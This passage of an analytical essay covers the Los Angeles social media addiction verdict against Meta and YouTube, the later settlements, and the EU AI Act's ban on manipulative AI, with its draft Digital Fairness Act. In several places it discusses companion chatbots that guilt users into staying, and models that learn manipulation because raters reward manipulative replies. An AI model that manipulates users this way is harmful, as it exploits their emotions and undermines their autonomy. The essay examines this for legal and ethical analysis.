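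The lawyers showed the jury internal Meta documents about attracting young users. One said that to win with teenagers, "we must bring them in as tweens". Another reported that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep using Instagram as rival apps. These documents are good evidence that Meta wanted children to use Instagram and measured whether they returned, but weaker evidence that anyone wanted children to feel unable to stop, since a comics publisher also hopes to win readers young and keep them. Kaley's lead lawyer, Mark Lanier, also relied on documents that he said showed top officials at both companies knew their products were harming young people.

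Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified that keeping young users safe had always been a priority, and asked why people would keep using a product if they were not having a good experience. The farewell experiments on companion apps suggest that people can do this, since they stayed longer without enjoying themselves more. When a girl leaves class to count her likes on Instagram, her choice is poor evidence that the app is good for her, especially if it helped create the urge.

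The companies argued that Kaley's troubles had other causes. Her medical records indicated emotional and physical abuse at home, and Meta said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. According to Google's data, her viewing of YouTube Shorts, its endless feed of short videos, averaged about a minute a day. That is evidence against Shorts having caused her problems, but it has little bearing on her childhood, because Shorts launched in 2020, when she was about 14.

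### The verdict and what followed

On 25 March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found that both companies were negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in causing Kaley's harm. Her lawyers did not have to prove that it was the only cause. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that jurors also decided that both companies knew their platforms were dangerous to minors, or likely to be, and had failed to give adequate warning. Nine of the twelve jurors had to agree on each claim, and two consistently disagreed with the other ten.

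The jury put 70 per cent of the responsibility on Meta and 30 per cent on YouTube. It awarded Kaley $3 million in compensatory damages. After finding that the companies had acted with "malice, oppression or fraud", it recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, $2.1 million from Meta and $900,000 from YouTube.

Both companies asked the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, to overturn the verdict. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* summarises Meta's argument that Kaley was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms themselves. Researchers could test the factual claim behind this legal argument by giving some users the same posts in a feed that stops after twenty and sends no notifications. If they checked it as often as other users checked the usual feed, the posts would be the attraction. Likes are harder to classify, because they come from other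 users but Instagram decided to count and display them.

Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict on 9 June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July, and YouTube followed on 13 July, ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports. There were no reports of a decision on either appeal by early December. Section 230 is likely to be central to the appeals. In April, Massachusetts' highest court ruled in the state's case against Meta that the law does not automatically protect companies from claims about how they design their products.

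Kaley's case was a test case for about 2,000 others, but no second verdict has followed in Los Angeles. The next trial there was to cover the claims of two teenagers, S.J. and K.D.B., who said they had started using YouTube as early as age three. Both had settled with TikTok and YouTube. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026) reports that Meta settled with S.J. days before the trial and with K.D.B. on 30 October, which left Snap as the only defendant. Snap settled with both on 2 November. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that the lawyers were still choosing a jury. It is therefore still unknown whether other jurors would agree with Kaley's.

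In March, the day before Kaley's verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms, in a case about whether it had failed to protect children from sexual predators. In August, a related New Mexico case led to a judgment of nearly $1 billion. In October, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about privacy and hate speech, and Meta said it would appeal. The March and October decisions were about deception, and a company can deceive people about its product without changing what they want.

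### Carelessness, disregard and intent

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message is negligent, even if he meant no harm. The jury could therefore hold the companies liable without deciding that anyone wanted to hurt Kaley or make her crave Instagram. Graff's comparison of social media with a neglected building relies on the same idea.

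Punitive damages require more, because they are meant to punish the defendant. California law allows them only if there is clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes both intending to injure someone and despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. The driver would come much closer to this if he knew his brakes had failed and still drove past a school at the end of the school day. When the defendant is a company, an officer, director or managing agent must have acted in this way or approved it. It would not be enough if one Telos employee knew that party photos upset people and another sold the adverts without knowing this. Documents from senior executives are therefore especially important.

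The jury found "malice, oppression or fraud", so its finding does not establish that the companies intended any harm. Nor does it establish that they manipulated Kaley. A jury could have made the same findings if the companies had knowingly sold children scooters with faulty brakes, which would not have changed anyone's wants. People can also manipulate someone without being negligent, as the martini drinker's friends perhaps did when they shared articles about calories for her benefit.

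Whether the companies manipulated Kaley depends on which account of manipulation we accept. The documents show that the companies wanted children to return, but do not clearly show that they wanted to distort children's desires or override their decisions, as Noggle's and Baron's accounts require. On the hidden-influence view, the answer is mixed. Joseph VanZandt, another of the lawyers, accused the companies of concealing addictive features. Anyone can see that a feed has no end, but users could not see the companies' research on its effects.

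The case for manipulation is stronger under the explanatory condition, at least for automatic play. If YouTube kept that feature because tests showed that people watched more with it, its effect on viewers helps explain why it is there. The feature arguably also bypasses their judgement, because the next video starts unless they decide to stop it. But the evidence for manipulation would differ from the evidence for negligence. A memo recording that automatic play had increased viewing would help to show manipulation, even if nobody suspected any danger, while a study showing that it disturbed children's sleep would help to show negligence, even if the company had introduced it purely for convenience.

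### Is a craving a changed preference?

Kaley's craving counts as a preference because she repeatedly chose her phone over other things. But she could have made those choices without approving of the craving or enjoying what she chose, just as Frankfurt's unwilling addict chooses the drug despite wishing he did not want it.

Elster treats addiction and adaptation as separate mechanisms. The fox loses interest in grapes because he cannot get them, whether or not he has ever tasted one. An addict's wants change because he has had the drug, and if it runs out, he will probably crave it for a while. Kaley could open her feed at any time, and her craving for it resembles the addict's, so "adaptation" is the wrong word.

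Leo's taste for outrage also grew with exposure, but that alone doesn't make it an addiction, since his taste for chess would grow with exposure too. Addiction usually involves a want that persists against a person's own judgement or after the pleasure has gone. Scientists still disagree about how well this describes social media use. Scientific American reports that some research finds an addictive effect roughly like that of gambling, while other studies find that young people who use social media in moderation have higher overall well-being than those who don't use it at all. These comparisons may partly reflect which teenagers become moderate users, but they are still a reason not to assume that every teenager who likes Instagram has a craving for it.

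Elster's test for adaptation was to return people to their old situation and see whether their old wants came back. Suppose a teenager spends six weeks at a summer camp without phones. If she loses interest in Instagram there and doesn't regain it at home, she had probably just got used to having it around. If she is back to four hours a day after the first notification, addiction is more likely. But a girl who had learned that Instagram was a good way to keep up with her friends would go back to it too, so we would also have to ask her whether she was glad she had.

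That question is harder to answer for children than it was for Beth. We could judge Beth's new values by the views she had reached before the dean interfered, but a child who starts watching YouTube at three has no earlier views about how to spend her time. Kaley's testimony suggests that she now regards her craving as harmful, but it doesn't show what she would have said at nine. The nearest substitute for a young child's earlier views is probably what her parents would have accepted if they had known the risks, which is one reason to warn parents.

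Adaptation may still have played a part in cases like Kaley's. A child who sees less of her friends because she is always online may come to think she cannot have friends, and then stop wanting them. An unhappy home could have a similar effect if a child turns to her phone because better company seems out of reach. The defence's evidence about Kaley's home may therefore help explain why the apps appealed to her so much, without showing that their design made no difference.

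A want can be an addiction whether or not anyone manipulated the person who has it. People can become dependent on ordinary coffee without anyone manipulating them. If a café secretly doubled the caffeine in its coffee to bring customers back, their dependence would feel much the same, but the café would have manipulated them.

### Remedies for a craving

Damages do not depend on any of these diagnoses, since Kaley needs compensation for the harm whatever we call her craving. Damages may also deter companies, but one award of this size will not deter them much. Kopp (2026), in *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine*, estimates that Meta makes $1.7 billion in profit in roughly ten days. At that rate, it would earn its 70 per cent share of Kaley's $6 million award in a little over half an hour. If all 2,000 or so related cases brought the same award, the two companies would owe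 about $12 billion, so the number of claims gives them more reason to change than any single verdict does.

A warning would have been little use to Kaley at six, though it might have helped her parents keep her off YouTube. Once a teenager has a craving, knowing about the risk may not help her much, because the craving, unlike the subliminal adverts, does not depend on her ignorance. Voluntary reminders seem to have similar limits. At the states' trial against Meta in Oakland, lawyers questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about "Take a Break", a feature that prompted teenagers to close the app. OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026) reports the lawyers' claim that Meta had promoted the feature publicly although very few teenagers used it.

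That trial began on 18 August and ended eight days later in a settlement, which Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the same day. Meta agreed to pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories up to $17.1 billion over ten years, and Texas made a separate deal worth more than $1 billion. Kerr County Lead's *Federal judge approves Meta settlement sending over $1 billion to Texas* gives the guaranteed part of the larger deal as $12.1 billion. The rest depends on TikTok and YouTube adopting similar restrictions and making payments of their own. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that individuals and school districts can still bring their own claims.

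California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) sets out the main changes for users under 18:

- They can spend two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, and cannot use either between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the limits.
- Meta will by default silence notifications during the school day and from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.
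- Meta will hide the number of likes and remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.
- Teenagers can choose a feed that is not personalised.

The Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta* (2026) adds that Meta must interrupt teenagers after 15 minutes of continuous use, and again after 60 and 90 minutes of total use, with breaks that become longer and harder to miss. Meta must also prompt them to consider turning off autoplay and the personalised feed.

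These measures suit a diagnosis of addiction quite well. They limit exposure, remove some of the cues that bring people back and make stopping easier. Massachusetts plans to spend part of its share on mental health services for those who already have a craving. It will also pay for after-school, summer and outdoor programmes. These are the sort of remedy needed for adaptation, because they give teenagers other things to want.

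If the problem is manipulation, the settlement should change what Meta's software is trained to achieve, but Kopp argues that it does not. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) makes a similar complaint. Meta can still use data about teenagers' behaviour to work out how to hold their attention, and the personalised feed stays on unless a teenager turns it off or a parent requires it to be off. The low uptake of "Take a Break" suggests that few teenagers will turn the feed off on their own.

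A time limit can make it less profitable to create a craving, even though the critics are right that the objective stays the same. Suppose a girl spends 90 minutes a day on Instagram and would spend four hours if she developed a craving. Without a limit, Meta would gain 150 minutes of her attention a day. With the two-hour limit it would gain only 30, and with a one-hour limit it would gain nothing. The limit falls to one hour if other platforms accept similar terms, so their decision affects Meta's incentive as well as teenagers who might switch apps. Meta (2026) says that the protections will be truly effective only if TikTok and YouTube adopt them.

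The limits will not remove the incentive entirely. Meta could earn more from each minute, and a craving acquired at 16 would become profitable when the limits end at 18. The limits also fail if teenagers get around them, and Daily Journal reports that Gonzalez Rogers was worried about evasion of the parental controls. Kopp adds that Meta runs the systems that estimate users' ages and has a commercial interest in the estimates.

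The agreement provides for an independent auditor with access to Meta's data and systems. Besides checking that the limits are on, the auditor could measure how much people use the apps after they turn eighteen. If those who grew up with a two-hour limit went straight to four hours a day, the limit would have restrained their use for a few years without preventing the craving.

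## The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

Kaley could sue only after she had been harmed. The European Union's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence that came into force in August 2024, also contains bans meant to keep certain systems away from people in the first place. The bans are in Article 5 and have applied since 2 February 2025. Two of them concern manipulation. The broader one, Article 5(1)(a), covers an AI system that meets four conditions:

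1. Somebody places it on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. It deploys subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to those people or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

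The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) gives the fullest account of what these words mean. The Commission, which proposes EU laws and helps enforce them, published it two days after the bans began to apply. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle a dispute about the text. The Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Both the supplier of a system and an organisation that uses it can be fined.

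### Which techniques count

The New Jersey cinema's flashed adverts are a textbook example of a subliminal technique, and EU law already bans such techniques in broadcast advertising. But the European Commission also counts influence as subliminal when people notice it without knowing how it works or how it affects their values and opinions. Read literally, this would cover almost any recommender, since few people know what their feed does to their opinions. The Commission probably doesn't intend that, because it treats personalised recommendations as persuasion rather than manipulation if the algorithm is transparent and respects users' preferences and controls.

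The Commission interprets manipulative techniques as those that are designed to, or objectively aim to, influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, often by exploiting a bias or a difficult situation. Under the Act's preamble, the ban also covers cases where people know that something is trying to influence them but cannot control or resist it. The law is therefore consistent with Klenk's view that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden, although it may not cover someone who could easily have resisted.

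Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, as when a chatbot imitates a relative's voice to get money. A chatbot that merely gets a fact wrong will usually fall outside the ban if its provider has warned users about mistakes, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health. Labelling a chatbot as AI reduces the risk of deception, but the Commission accepts that some people may still be deceived, and the ban can still apply.

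### Purpose without an intention

The word "purposefully" seems to require an intention, but "or the effect" seems to make one unnecessary. The European Commission says that an intention to distort behaviour is sufficient but not necessary. The objective may belong to the provider, the organisation using the system or the system itself. On this reading, an authority can act without settling the philosophical dispute over whether manipulation requires an intention.

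The Commission also expects some systems to learn manipulation without anyone intending it. A model may pick it up from training data that contains many examples, or because people rate manipulative replies more highly, as happened in the experiments with simulated therapy users. However, the Commission would not call manipulative behaviour purposeful if it is "merely incidental" and the provider has taken suitable precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely.

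The guidelines do not explain how to recognise incidental behaviour, but the explanatory condition suggests a way. If a companion chatbot begs users to stay more often after its maker starts rewarding long conversations, the begging is hard to call incidental. An authority could check by comparing versions of the model from before and after the change.

A company could still dispute the Commission's reading in court. In the Act, "effect" describes the distortion of behaviour and "purposefully" describes the technique, so a company might argue that somebody must choose the technique even though nobody has to intend the distortion. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* agrees with the Commission that the ban applies without intent to manipulate. That reading also fits the aim of preventing harm better, since users need protection from a learned technique as much as from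 a designed one. But the company's argument is not absurd, and the fines are large enough to make it worth trying.

### Distorted decisions and significant harm

For the third condition, the European Commission borrows from consumer law. An authority doesn't have to prove that the technique has changed anyone's behaviour, only that it is likely to. The authority usually considers the effect on an average member of the group the system targets, but if the manipulation is tailored to one person, it can consider the effect on that person instead. Making an informed decision includes understanding how the system might affect your behaviour. This could matter to someone like Leo, who didn't know that a single outraged post would make him want more.

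Significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The Commission considers how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it can be undone, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. But each person's harm must be significant, so a tiny loss to each of ten million people would not be enough. It also matters whether the provider could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it, so a company like Telos could not protect itself by never testing its feed.

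The harm condition leaves a lot of manipulation legal under the Act, because Article 5 allows a system to covertly change what people want if the change is unlikely to do them serious harm. In one of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to steer people away from smoking. The ban doesn't cover it because, although users may feel temporary stress and discomfort while quitting, their health improves. Colburn's smoker decided to hire a hypnotist, but the Commission's example does not specify that the chatbot's users agreed to subliminal treatment.

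Consent does matter in another example, a language course that teaches through subliminal techniques. The Commission does not regard the course as manipulative if it is open about its methods and people freely choose to take it. The Commission exempts lawful persuasion for similar reasons, since it gives people accurate information and leaves them able to evaluate it. Advertising is not manipulative in itself, even when AI personalises it.

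### Children and other vulnerable people

The second ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but an authority need not show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission explains that children and other vulnerable people already have less capacity to protect themselves.

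Its examples include a toy that rewards children for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects, and a game that uses AI to work out which unpredictable rewards will keep each child playing. The game resembles the social media features at issue in Kaley's case, but Article 5 applies only to AI systems. These may include the software that chooses posts for an endless page, but not the page itself.

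Poverty counts as a vulnerability, and temporary unemployment may. Loneliness does not, because anyone can be lonely. This exclusion is awkward in the case of companion apps, whose loneliest users may be the easiest to keep. The Commission says that exploiting loneliness may still violate the broader ban, but then the authority has to prove that the app impaired the user's ability to decide.

### A feed and a chatbot under Article 5

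Suppose Leo is an adult in Lyon whose feed has given him a taste for outrage over six months. The company offers the feed in the EU, so the first condition is met. Whether the feed uses a manipulative technique depends on how it was trained. If the company rewards the system for clicks over several months, and the system shows Leo outrage because he will want more of it later, the technique looks purposeful. If the change in his taste is a side effect of rewarding the system for immediate clicks, the company can call the change incidental, provided it has taken precautions.

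The third condition is harder to apply to a slow change. By the sixth month Leo clicks on outrage because he likes it, and nothing prevents him from understanding the post in front of him. An authority would have to argue that his earlier clicks were uninformed because he didn't know where they would lead. It would also have to say what he would have done otherwise, which was hard to decide even in the simulations.

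Even if the authority won that argument, the feed would probably be legal under Article 5, because Leo's new taste is not a significant harm. The answer would change if the feed were likely to make him seriously anxious or depressed, or if he were 14 and the feed showed him posts about extreme dieting because they held his attention. The European Commission mentions eating disorders and depression among the harms that addictive systems can do to young people.

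Suppose a companion chatbot, also on the market, answers every goodbye by telling the user how much her leaving will hurt it. Guilt is a familiar manipulative technique, and the claim to be hurt may be deceptive. It is less clear that the chatbot impairs her decision enough for the ban to apply, because most people in the farewell experiments soon left anyway.

Harm is again the main obstacle. Even the most effective farewell in those experiments kept people only 82 seconds longer than an ordinary one. If it worked equally well every night, a user would lose a little over eight hours a year, which is annoying but hardly a significant harm. According to the Commission, the ban does not cover a companion app that makes itself appealing and keeps users engaged if it is not likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. The ban may cover an app that makes people emotionally dependent,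 with a risk of suicidal behaviour. The chatbot's plea would therefore be illegal if it were likely to keep a dependent user from sleeping or seeking help for months, but not if it only made her go to bed later.

### The missing preferences

Matija Franklin and colleagues criticised the draft of this ban in *The EU’s AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*. The draft covered only subliminal techniques, and they cited a meta-analysis that found these had a small, statistically insignificant effect. They also thought it defined vulnerability and harm too narrowly. Their deeper objection was that what people do affects what they later want. A system that repeatedly nudges someone's behaviour can change her preferences, then learn from the new ones and push further. Each nudge may be too small to count as manipulation even if the total effect is large.

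In their earlier paper on preference change, Franklin and colleagues had given the draft some credit for recognising that the method of influence matters as well as the result. The final text goes further by adding manipulative and deceptive techniques to subliminal ones, which was the first of the article's five recommendations. It meets the others only in part, if at all:

| Recommendation | Article 5 and the guidelines |
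|---|---|
| Cover techniques that are not subliminal | Yes |
| Regulate experiments that materially alter behaviour without informed consent | Article 5 has no such rule, and research before release is exempt from the Act |
| Audit services for features that change behaviour or preferences against people's interests | No such audit, though the Commission encourages providers to prevent harm |
| Treat measurable psychological differences as vulnerabilities when a system exploits them | Not in Article 5(1)(b), but exploiting them may fall under Article 5(1)(a) |
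| Count lost time and lost autonomy as harms | Time is missing, and impaired autonomy does not count as a harm by itself |

The text still doesn't mention preferences, only behaviour and decisions. The European Commission partly fills this gap by writing that subliminal techniques can affect how people form values, that manipulation can distort how they form opinions and beliefs, and that exploitative services can shape children's values. But these remarks help to explain how a system might produce harmful behaviour. A changed preference that leads to no significant harm, like Leo's, stays outside the ban.

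The objection is right about this gap, but adding "preferences" to the list of things a system must not distort would be a hard way to close it. Chess lessons change preferences too, and the simulations showed that a rule based only on the size of a change would penalise them as heavily as outrage. Harmful behaviour is also easier to prove in court than a change in someone's tastes. A better amendment might require large services to test whether their systems change what people want and to ask users whether they welcome the change. This would resemble the audits Franklin and colleagues proposed, and would not require a judge to decide which tastes are good for Leo.

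### Deceptive interfaces and addictive design

Other EU laws cover some of the manipulation that Article 5 does not. Under Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, online platforms must not design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially distort their ability to make free decisions. Such designs are often called dark patterns and include cancel buttons hidden behind several menus. The rule does not require significant harm. But EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that it applies only to online platforms and excludes practices already covered by the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices or by its data protection law.

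The EU has been slower to deal with addictive design. The European Parliament asked for legislation against it in December 2023, according to the Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act*. The Commission responded in the autumn of 2026 by proposing the KIDS Act, which covers children's safety online, and the Digital Fairness Act. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that these proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in the provisions that create legal duties.

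The Commission published its draft Digital Fairness Act on 11 November. It would ban every business that deals with consumers online from using manipulative interfaces, and would allow the Commission to fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover for some widespread infringements. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the draft counts continuing to use a service as a commercial decision, even if the consumer buys nothing. The draft also recognises that people's circumstances can make them vulnerable, whatever their age or health.

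These provisions fit the chatbot much better than Article 5 of the AI Act does, because staying for another minute would count as a commercial decision and nobody would have to show that the extra minute did serious harm. The draft also bans ten dark patterns outright. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions as one of them. Depending on the final wording, that could cover a chatbot that responds to every goodbye with another plea to stay.

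The draft does less about the feed. Article 17 covers autoplay, endless scrolling, rewards for daily use and some interactions with AI, but it mostly requires companies to let users turn them off. The Commission considered having such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), objects that this leaves users to protect themselves. She points out that 58 per cent of those who supported EU action on addictive design in the Commission's consultation wanted such features off until the user turned them on. EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) had asked for the same default.

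The default setting probably matters more than the option to change it, given how few teenagers used Instagram's "Take a Break". But neither version would require a company to change what its recommender learns to maximise, so Leo could turn off endless scrolling and still find outrage at the top of every page.

The Commission does count lost time as a harm, as Franklin and colleagues wanted. It estimates that the proposal's measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of their time. But the Digital Fairness Act is still only a proposal. In mid-November the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had yet to take positions on it, and the rules would apply only a year after coming into force.

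### What a ban adds

Courts award damages only after an injury, and only if somebody sues. A ban can stop a system before it has hurt anyone, because Article 5 applies when a company first offers the system and requires only that significant harm be reasonably likely. Under a ban, the company also can't pay compensation and carry on. The fine can be much larger than most awards of damages, and a company with a turnover of €100 billion could face one of €7 billion.

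Disclosure leaves the system in place and relies on people to resist it. This works against influences that depend on ignorance, but people can still feel guilt or craving after a warning. A ban requires the company to change instead. *Chapter II*, an online guide to Article 5, states that no assessment, paperwork or consent can make a prohibited practice legal. This rule is valuable when a system can shape the person whose consent it needs, as the dean shaped Beth. Companies will still argue about consent at an earlier stage, because the Commission uses it to help decide whether a technique is manipulative.

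Enforcing a ban may be no quicker than suing. The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* argues that proving manipulation in court takes years, during which the harm continues and companies introduce new manipulative features. Article 5 could have the same problem, since an authority has to prove every condition and connect the technique to the harm. A list of forbidden practices is easier to enforce because an inspector can check an app for fake notifications without deciding what autonomy means.

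A list can also fail, because a system trained to keep people talking may find a tactic that nobody listed. The Digital Fairness Act combines a list with a general ban on manipulative interfaces, and would let the Commission add new practices without a new law. This seems the best available arrangement for the chatbot, since the list deals with familiar tactics quickly and the general ban gives the company a reason to look for others.

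A ban does not compensate people or restore their old wants. The AI Act leaves them free to claim damages under other laws, but money would not undo a change of taste. If an authority banned Leo's feed, he might look for outrage somewhere else, much as people on X kept following the activists they had found through its algorithm.
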